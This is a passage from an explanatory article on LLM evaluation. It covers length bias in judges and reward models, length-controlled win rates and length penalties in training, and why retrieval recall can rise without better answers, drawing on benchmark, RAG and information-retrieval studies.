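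The effect of best-of-n sampling on length depends on the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and found that the absolute value of this correlation averaged 0.10 across the five reward models. If the relationship is roughly linear, the top-scoring of 64 answers would differ from the average length by about a quarter of a standard deviation, longer or shorter depending on the reward model. Few users would notice that difference, but even a small correlation could change how a model writes under RLHF, which optimizes more strongly.

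### What extra text costs the user

Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark, YapBench, to measure how much chatbots write when a short answer is enough. It has 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages such as "help", factual questions with one short answer, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. If that answer has B characters and the model's reply has L, then

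$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters, so a 200-character reply scores 187. A model's overall index is the average of its median scores for the three kinds of prompt.

Across 76 models, the index ranged from 23 extra characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the test, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 226. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be due to chance. The excess also varied widely within a model. GPT-5 typically added 8.5 characters to a factual answer but 272.5 to its reply to an unclear message, where a brief clarifying question would have been enough.

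YapBench measures excess text, not harm. It involves no users and does not check whether replies are correct. Some of the text it counts as excess may help readers. When Borisov and colleagues asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation, not heat. They list this reply as an example of excess, but without the explanation, a reader who expected the Sahara might have thought the answer was wrong.

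Some evidence links longer replies to worse results. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated users who revealed what they wanted one piece at a time. They ran 15 models on six tasks, with ten conversations for each combination of model and instruction, and sorted each set of ten by average reply length. This compares long and short replies from the same model to the same request, so the pattern cannot arise merely because harder requests need longer replies.

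On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies had the best or nearly the best results, and those with the longest had the worst. The average score for writing code fell from 55.3 out of 100 in the shortest fifth to 42.5 in the longest. For database queries it fell from 43.8 to 31.3, and for summaries from 15.4 to 10.3. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a long reply contains more guesses about what the user wants, and that these guesses interfere with the model's later replies. A short reply is more likely to be a single clarifying question.

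Poor performance could also cause longer replies. In these simulations, a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, and solutions grew longer with each attempt. A conversation that was going badly would therefore continue and collect longer replies, which would produce at least part of the pattern even if length did no harm. An experiment could settle this by randomly instructing the model to reply briefly or at length. The simulated users also had no trouble reading long replies, so the study does not measure the effort or confusion that length might cause a person.

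### Telling detail from padding

Short answers can fail users too. On Laban and Hayashi's sixth task, which requires the model to call the right software tools with the right settings, conversations with the shortest replies scored 41.5, compared with 54.2 for those of medium length and 50.8 for the longest. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from about 485 words to about 182, and all five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. This test alone could not reveal a length bias, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would get every pair right. Together with the filler test, it shows that a judge can both reward padding and detect missing content, or at least that a preference for length often leads to the right choice.

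An experiment needs at least three versions of an answer to separate the effects of detail and padding. Suppose a customer of the router company has lost their connection after a software update. The short version gives the basic steps in 60 words. The detailed version has 180 words. It adds that the update erases the saved password on this router model and explains where to find the new one. The padded version also has 180 words, but the additional 120 only repeat the question, apologize and describe software updates in general. All three versions are equally accurate and have the same formatting.

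If S is the average score that the judge gives to a version, two differences matter:

$$\text{effect of padding} = S_{\text{padded}} - S_{\text{short}} \qquad\qquad \text{effect of detail} = S_{\text{detailed}} - S_{\text{padded}}$$

The first comparison adds words but no useful information, so a positive difference is length bias. A strongly negative difference would suggest the opposite fault, which Fein and colleagues found. The second comparison holds length constant, so it shows whether the judge gives higher scores for added information.

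The company can then send each version to a random third of the customers with this problem, contact them a few days later, and calculate the same two differences for the share who are back online. Suppose the padded and detailed versions both score well above the short one, but only the detailed version gets more customers back online. Then the judge is rewarding length, although only the added information helps customers. If the padded version gets fewer customers back online than the short one, the extra text is harmful.

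The follow-up is also necessary because whether a sentence is useful detail or padding can depend on the customer. Directions for finding the model number help someone who doesn't know it but waste the time of someone who gave it in their first message. A writer who sorts sentences into useful and useless ones will sometimes guess wrong, and so will a judge that sees only the answer. The team should therefore analyze the results separately for customers who gave different amounts of information, since the best length may differ between them.

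## Does correcting for length solve the problem?

Correcting for length solves part of the problem, because it makes it harder to raise a score by padding answers. It doesn't show that answers have become more useful, and in training it can make them worse. Engineers can correct the evaluation by adjusting a model's score after the judge has compared the answers, which leaves the answers unchanged. They can also correct the training reward, which changes what the model learns to write and can affect more than length.

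### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

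To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted probability of a win is

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta/\sigma)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

where logistic(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The model term is the general advantage of one model over the other. In the length term, Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the verdicts depend on it. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. In the instruction term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients allow the two models to respond differently to difficulty.

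At equal length Δ is zero, so the length term disappears. The corrected win rate is the average of what remains:

$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \cdot E_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model matches the baseline in everything but length, so that the model and instruction terms are zero. If φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the predicted chance of a win is 65%, compared with 50% without the length term.

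Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate (%), from concise to verbose prompt | Corrected win rate (%), from concise to verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
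| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |

The correction reduced the gap between the concise and verbose prompts from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and eliminated it for Mixtral. The improvement was smaller for the other two models. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by being verbose, compared with 15 before the correction, although the gain is smaller relative to its higher corrected scores. Some of the remaining difference may reflect better answers, since asking for detail can improve the content as well as lengthen it.

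Dubois and colleagues also tried to game the length-corrected win rate. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losses then came from very short answers, so the regression attributed them to length and predicted far better results at equal length. The corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. They then added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

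### What the corrected score leaves out

The main evidence that the correction improves the metric is that it brings the metric closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, found that the corrected metric had a correlation of only 0.91 among 20 top models, compared with 0.94 for its own competing benchmark. The two results are compatible, because models of similar quality are harder to rank. But Arena votes are themselves helpfulness scores, and voters may also prefer long answers. Neither study measured whether the answers solved users' problems.

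The correction also changes only the overall win rate. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that every individual verdict stays the same. If the router company's judge rates a padded answer above a short one, a corrected win rate will not help the company choose between them.

Correcting a win rate for length does not make the answers shorter. Two models can have the same corrected win rate even if one writes two paragraphs and the other writes two pages, and a customer whose internet is down has to read whichever answer they get. The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. If longer answers win because they include a step that customers need, the regression may attribute part of that advantage to length and subtract it.

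One alternative is to compare only answers of similar length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* does this as a check, using prompts where the model's answer is within 25% of the baseline's length. This avoids predicting verdicts on hypothetical answers, but the remaining prompts may not be typical.

### Is length-controlled AlpacaEval still in use?

The official AlpacaEval leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*. Its highest length-corrected score, 86%, belongs to NullModel, which its makers designed to show that the benchmark can be gamed.

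Researchers still use the metric to compare training methods, usually on small open models. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) treat the corrected win rate as their primary AlpacaEval result. Length correction has also spread to other benchmarks. Arena-Hard-v2 has a built-in length control, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses to recalculate scores from the same verdicts.

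Newer studies often change the judge, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses GPT-4o and warns that its results are not comparable with the leaderboard, and that the 0.98 correlation applies only to the original judge and baseline. It also points out that the standard error AlpacaEval reported for the corrected win rate, at most 0.26 points, covers only the fit of the regression. The raw win rate's standard error, which includes the chance selection of prompts, was up to 1.9 points. A one-point lead could therefore look decisive when it could easily be due to chance.

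Success on the corrected metric may not carry over to another benchmark either. *LSC-DPO* retested published models that had done well on AlpacaEval, using Arena-Hard with currently available judges. All the preference-trained models scored below the model they were trained from.

### Penalizing length in training

People sometimes want long answers, and a correction to the training reward has to account for this. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier corrections on a reward model for question answering. One balances the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The other, ODIN, splits the reward into a length part and a quality part and discards the length part. The uncorrected reward model matched people's preferences on 62.2% of answer pairs. Balancing lowered this to 59.1% and ODIN to 57.9%.

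The corrected models did worst on pairs that Bu and colleagues classified as length-sensitive, where the failure rate rose from 19% to about 45%. This figure exaggerates the harm, because they sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. A model that stops favoring length will get some pairs wrong where people chose the longer answer. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm. Bu and colleagues' own method, which uses the prompt to set how much length should count, reached 63.2% accuracy.

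Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when a model trains against a length penalty. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and scored its answers with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward for answer y to prompt x was

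$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where n_tok is the number of tokens. With λ = 8, an answer loses eight points of reward for every 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues trained four models with different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, 12 in total, and averaged the results:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
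| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Training with the strongest penalty made answers 17% shorter than training without one, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, fell by 15 percentage points. Calibration error, the typical gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, rose from 0.25 to 0.41. The chance that a correct answer came with more stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%, so stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right.

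Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when training stops exploiting one feature that the reward model scores highly and starts exploiting another. They argue that reward models give higher scores to confident answers, and that hedging takes words. A model trained to be brief can drop the hedges, which saves tokens and makes its answers sound more confident.

RLHF without the penalty (λ = 0) left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. How it did so is less certain. Stated confidence rose by only four points, so most of the growing gap between confidence and accuracy came from lost accuracy, and missing hedges alone would not explain that loss. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers drove the change, and they did not count refusals. The size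 of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8, based on four seeds, runs from 29% to 52%.

There was also little excess length to correct, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the original model's average. The weaker penalty returned length to about its original level, and its side effects were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment therefore shows that a strong penalty can do damage, but not that every penalty does. It also covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

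### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by confirming that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the answers people prefer. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such checks cannot show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature. This holds for any score calculated on the test set, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every answer in it.

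The proof uses an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, but only quality matters to users. The correction removes length from the sum. The features are uncorrelated in the test set, so the correction looks perfect there.

The language model's own answers can be different. Let r be the correlation between length and quality in the answers it writes before training, and s the correlation between length and confidence. Assume confidence and quality are uncorrelated and all features are approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1. If r is positive, a reward for length also selects for quality, so removing that reward loses some quality. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the averages change by

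$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{r}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{s}{\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 1, four starting models give four different results:

| r | s | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | The correction works |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts |
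| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same test set, reward model and correction, so their test scores are identical. The results differ only because the starting models combine the features differently, which nobody can learn from a test set of other answers. The third row counts as substitution even though confidence falls, because the definition includes shifts in either direction. If longer answers hedge more, s is negative and confidence rises, as it did in the training experiment.

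The theorem has an exception when the test answers come from the starting model, because evaluators who know β can then reweight those answers to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes.

A second theorem gives a sufficient test for telling the four results apart. Evaluators train one model on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare the quality of their outputs and the average of every other feature that should not matter. The test is sufficient almost by definition, since these differences define the four results. It is difficult in practice because evaluators must measure quality well and think of the right features. In the training experiment, a team that measured quality only with multiple-choice questions would have seen no harm.

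Length-controlled AlpacaEval passes part of this test, because it compares answers that the trained model wrote. But it reports no feature besides length, so it cannot show, for example, whether the answers' confidence has changed.

### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections. They applied each one to five reward models and used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, a method called best-of-n sampling. A correction by Huang and colleagues estimates how scores rise with length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt,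 so the correction did not reduce the correlation that affects which answer is chosen. On school mathematics, it lowered the accuracy of the answers chosen by one reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A method by Fein and colleagues removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt. It reduced the same-prompt correlation for all five reward models and improved the corrected win rate for four of them. For the fifth, the win rate against uncorrected selection was 46.2%. The two papers share several authors, so an independent comparison would be useful. Small differences in corrected win rates also call for caution, because the metric still depends on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length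 changed.

They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, many of which concern length. None showed that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. Five showed worse results in at least one setting, two of them only in the retest. Twelve reported better outputs but did not track enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on output quality. Many of these corrections may work, but the published results cannot rule out that they replaced one bias with another. No surveyed work measured confidence in the trained model's outputs, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

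### What a team can claim

A team that reports a length-controlled win rate can claim that verbosity affects this score less than it affects the raw win rate. The score estimates how often a particular judge would prefer the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. It does not measure whether the answers' actual length suits the reader.

A team that trains a model with a length penalty can most safely claim that the penalty shortened that model's answers on the prompts tested. To claim that the answers are also as good as before, the team would need to compare them with those of a model trained without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, and repeating the test with a second starting model. They include sycophancy because sycophantic answers can be shorter. In 14,375 answers to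 people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. The penalty in their training experiment did not clearly change sycophancy, but another model might respond differently. A team that finds no change in any of these features still can't rule out substitution involving features it didn't measure.

The router company's penalty might lead its assistant to omit a sentence such as "This works only if your router has two antennas." The answer would be shorter and sound more certain, but a customer whose router doesn't have two antennas would follow instructions that cannot work. The company could check for this by repeating its customer follow-up with the old and new assistants.

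## Why can retrieval recall@10 rise while answers get no better?

The router company's other metric, recall@10, measures an earlier stage than the helpfulness score does, before the assistant writes anything. Even when a help page is in the first ten search results, several more steps must go right before it can help a customer. A change that improves the search can make those steps worse, so recall can rise while the number of correct answers stays the same.

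### What the pipeline can lose

Suppose a customer asks how to get back online after a software update. The retriever may miss the right help page altogether. If it finds the page, the ranking step may put it ninth, below pages about older routers. The packing step then fills the context, the text that the language model receives along with the question. Space is limited, so this step may cut the ninth page. When the model reads the context, it may overlook the important line or follow a page about the wrong router. When it writes the answer, it may leave out a step or cite the wrong page. (The next section deals with citation errors.)

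Imagine that the company replaces its retriever and tests both versions on 100 questions, each of which needs one help page:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Right page among the first ten results | 70 | 90 |
| Right page still in the context | 56 (80% of 70) | 58.5 (65% of 90) |
| Correct answers | 44.8 (80% of 56) | 43.9 (75% of 58.5) |

Recall@10 rises from 70% to 90%, but the number of correct answers falls from about 45 to about 44. The new retriever finds the right page for 20 more questions, but the model receives the right page for only two or three more.

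Recall@10 could easily rise without better answers if the context has room for only five pages. The new retriever may have moved many of the right pages from below tenth place to between sixth and tenth. Recall@10 counts these pages, but the packing step drops them. The new retriever may also be better at finding pages that resemble the question, including pages about similar routers. The model then has more wrong pages that look relevant, and it is less likely to draw the correct answer from what it reads.

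If r is the share of questions with the right page retrieved, p the share of those pages that survive packing, and a the share of surviving pages that lead to a correct answer, then

$$\text{share correct} = r \times p \times a$$

Raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 improves the result only if p × a falls by less than 22%. Here it falls by 24%, from 0.64 to 0.49. The formula leaves out questions that the model can answer from memory, which matter a great deal for strong models.

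In this example, measuring recall@5 would have revealed the problem, because the packing step keeps the first five pages. Many systems instead cut pages into snippets and choose among them, so a team has to look at the context the model receives.

### Whether the answer reaches the model

*Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) measured how often packing loses the answer. The main tests used 500 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Several packing methods chose snippets to fit a budget of 160 tokens, a little over 100 words, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered from them. Even when the first five search results included every document the question needed, packing lost the answer 27% of the time. Exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, was 0.50 when the packed context contained the answer and 0.11 when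 it did not.

Bala calls the measure behind these figures answer-in-context. If A is the set of accepted answers to a question and C is the packed context, then

$$\text{answer-in-context} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some answer in } A \text{ appears word for word in } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The comparison ignores minor differences in form. On HotpotQA, the correlation with F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference, was 0.50 for answer-in-context and 0.31 for recall@5.

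A higher correlation is expected, because a model that mostly copies short answers from its context will do better when the answer is there. Bala's comparison of packing methods is stronger evidence, because every method chose from the same search results and so had identical recall. Filling the context with the most relevant snippets gave an F1 of 0.400, while choosing snippets that complement each other gave 0.451. LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting individual words, scored 0.326, and its context contained the answer 24 percentage points less often than the complementary snippets did. On a different dataset, the complementary method brought more of the needed documents into the context than a simpler rule did, but not more of the answers, and F1 did not improve.

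The measure has several limits:

- It misses paraphrases, so the 27% somewhat overstates the loss from packing.
- It can count accidental matches. A short answer such as "no" or "2019" may appear in a passage that has nothing to do with the question.
- It requires reference answers, so a team can calculate it on a test set but not on live conversations.

For longer answers, which rarely appear word for word, Bala proposes a graded version. It slides a window twice as long as the reference answer across the context and records the largest share of the answer's words that any window contains. Suppose the reference is "hold the reset button for ten seconds", which has seven words. If the best 14-word window contains five of them, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. On ExpertQA, where the answers are long and the original measure was always zero, the graded version had a correlation of 0.32 with F1. It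 still compares words, not meanings, so a help page that warns customers never to hold the reset button for ten seconds would get a perfect score.

The budget of 160 tokens is also tiny. Bala tried budgets up to 224 tokens, but many current products could fit all ten help pages into the context. Packing would then lose much less, and a larger share of the failures would come from how the model reads the context. Such failures were already common in Bala's tests, where half the answers did not match the reference even though the context contained it. A larger model did not help, as a 32-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.438 with the same complementary snippets, compared with 0.451 for a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.

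### Two meanings of recall

When an engineer reports that recall@10 rose from 0.85 to 0.98, the number may have nothing to do with relevant documents. Many retrievers turn each document and each question into a vector, a list of numbers, and look for the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. Comparing the question with every document is slow, so large systems use approximate nearest neighbour (ANN) search, which is faster but misses some of the closest documents. Engineers who work on ANN search also use the name recall@k, but for the share of the exact nearest neighbours that the fast search finds:

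$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{|\widetilde{N}_k \cap N_k|}{k}$$

Here N_k is the set of the k closest documents, and Ñ_k is the set that the fast search returned. Nobody needs to judge whether any of these documents is relevant.

Neighbour recall can differ completely from recall of relevant pages. If the ten closest vectors all belong to pages about older routers, a fast search that returns exactly those pages has a neighbour recall of 1 but finds nothing relevant. If the right page is the second closest and the fast search returns the 11th to 14th closest pages instead of the seventh to tenth, neighbour recall drops to 0.6 but the results still include the right page.

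Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, tested how much neighbour recall matters for answers. For each question, Llama 3.1 8B received ten documents. The experiment replaced some of the exact nearest neighbours with the documents just outside the top ten, which lowered neighbour recall from 1.0 to 0.4 in steps. Three of the datasets had reference answers written by people:

| Dataset | LLM grade out of 10, range across recall levels | Similarity to the reference answer, range across recall levels |
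|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.13–9.19 | 0.52–0.55 |
| MS-MARCO | 8.95–9.01 | 0.51–0.53 |
| PubMedQA | 8.66–8.73 | 0.75–0.76 |

Answer quality hardly changed, plausibly because the fifteenth closest document is often about as useful as the eighth. The test was mild, though, since a real search that goes wrong may return much more distant documents. The result could also depend on which four exact neighbours remain at a recall of 0.4. If they were the four closest, the model would keep the best evidence.

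The scores may also not be sensitive enough. Grades near 9 leave little room for differences, and an answer that names the wrong router can still closely resemble the correct answer. A run with random documents, or none, would show whether bad retrieval lowers these scores at all.

Dimitropoulos recommends a measure based on distance instead. It divides the distance of each returned document by that of the exact neighbour with the same rank, averages these ratios, and takes the inverse of the average. If every returned document is 5% further away than it should be, the measure is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. In the tests with answers, it never fell below 0.93, so it followed answer quality much more closely than neighbour recall did. For five search algorithms, reaching a neighbour recall of 0.95 among 100 results took on average 1.9 to 9.4 times as many distance calculations as reaching 0.95 on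 the new measure, partly because 0.95 is a more lenient target on the new scale. Like neighbour recall, the new measure relies on close documents being relevant.

### Answers with and without retrieval

Even a relevant document can make an answer worse. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives an example in which a language model correctly names Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the basketball player with the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. The retriever then supplies a passage about a player who won the award a record six times, without naming him, and the model no longer answers correctly. The passage counts as relevant, so it raises recall. Tian and colleagues define the utility of retrieved documents as answer quality with them minus answer quality without them, so the utility here is negative.

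*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in detail. In the December 2026 revision, 18 medical experts contributed 80,482 annotations on 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without retrieval. The study listed 1,924 "must-have statements" needed for adequate answers, and the experts checked which ones the retrieved passages supported and which ones the answers included.

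The conventional pipeline gave the models the top 16 passages for each question. Only 21.8% of these passages supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements, which is the study's closest equivalent to recall. Retrieving more passages raised this coverage slowly but also added irrelevant text. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer included some of that material.

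Retrieval did not improve the answers overall. The share of GPT-4o's responses without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of must-have statements that the answers covered fell by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 5.3 for Llama. GPT-4o's six-point drop in factuality is a net change of only 12 of 200 responses, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual. The study is therefore stronger evidence that conventional retrieval didn't help than that it did harm.

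The effect on completeness depended on whether the evidence for a must-have statement reached the model and whether the model cited it:

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o: coverage without and with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: coverage without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

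A model that includes a statement is more likely to cite a passage for it, so the first two rows would differ somewhat even if citing a passage did not make an answer more complete. The last row avoids this problem because the retriever ran before the models wrote anything. When the passages lacked the evidence for a statement that the models had included without retrieval, the models often left it out.

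Let s be the share of statements with retrieved evidence, g the average gain for those statements, and h the average loss for the others. The net effect of retrieval is then

$$\text{net effect} = s\,g - (1 - s)\,h$$

and retrieval helps only if s is greater than h/(g + h). Combining the first two rows of the table gives a gain of about 2.2 points for Llama, compared with a loss of 7.3. If these averages stayed the same, the retriever would need to cover about 77% of the must-have statements for Llama to break even. For GPT-4o the figure is about 58%. These are rough estimates, but they show how better recall could leave a system worse than one with no retrieval. If coverage for Llama rose from 41% to 60%, the answers would improve but still be less complete than those Llama writes from memory.

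### Which models gained from a better pipeline

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both problems. To find more of the evidence, they used the model's own first answer as the search query in place of the question. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a filter on the experts' labels and applied it to the top 256 results. They tested this enhanced pipeline with nine models on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks:

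| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Enhanced retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
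| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The enhanced pipeline beat the conventional one for every model. Compared with no retrieval, it added 6.6 points for the weakest model but took one point from each of the two strongest. GPT-4o's gain of half a point could be due to chance. The pattern was similar on 1,278 case puzzles from the medical journal JAMA, where the enhanced pipeline added 5.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points with conventional retrieval and 1.0 with the enhanced version.

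A team that compared only the two retrieval systems would have reported an improvement for GPT-5.4 without noticing that the model did better with no retrieval. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend testing against the same model without retrieval, and repeating the test whenever the model, the retriever or the document collection changes.

Strong models probably gain less because they can already answer most of the questions in these benchmarks without retrieval, so relevant passages add little while irrelevant ones can still mislead them. This might not apply to questions about a hospital's own protocols, a newly revised guideline or the router company's notes on last week's update, since a model cannot have learned these in training.

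Retrieval remained unreliable even though the answers improved. Experts examined the passages retrieved for 27 of the JAMA cases. The enhanced pipeline raised the coverage of must-have statements among the top eight passages from 33.6% to 41.1%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six. Searching with the model's first answer can also repeat that answer's mistakes. In one child's case, the model first suspected parvovirus, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and none about ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

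### Do better search results help people?

Researchers asked a similar question about search engines long before language models could read the results. A batch evaluation runs a fixed set of queries and scores the results against relevance labels, with no user involved. Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, tested whether users also do better when these scores improve. On 14 topics from earlier experiments, a newer ranking formula raised average precision by 81%. Average precision is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the list.

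They then asked 24 librarians and graduate students to search on six new topics, half with the old formula and half with the new one. One task was to name as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar. With the new formula, the searchers saved documents covering 39% of the correct items, compared with 33% for the old one. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

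This result can be hard to interpret because the batch advantage had also shrunk, to 17.6% on the six new topics, about the same as the 18% improvement among the searchers. The averages do not contradict each other, and a study with six topics could easily miss a moderate benefit. The results for individual topics are more informative. On declining birth rates, the new formula's batch score was four times the old one's, but the searchers did no better. On two other topics, the batch score fell by 26% and 57%, but the searchers did no worse.

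Turpin and Hersh (2001) followed up with a question-answering task in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*. Average precision was 0.27 for one system and 0.35 for the other, but people did not answer significantly more questions with the higher-scoring system.

Larger differences in retrieval quality do seem to help. *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008) had 56 people search on 56 topics, using the best and the worst of three search engines for each topic. Average precision was 0.20 for the better engine and 0.05 for the worse one. People typically saved 3.4 relevant documents in seven minutes with the better engine, compared with 2.2 with the worse one. They also found the first one sooner and were more satisfied. But in the quarter of topics with the smallest relative difference, where average precision was 0.14 and 0.11, the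 number of relevant documents they saved did not differ significantly. Most retriever upgrades produce a difference closer to this smaller one.

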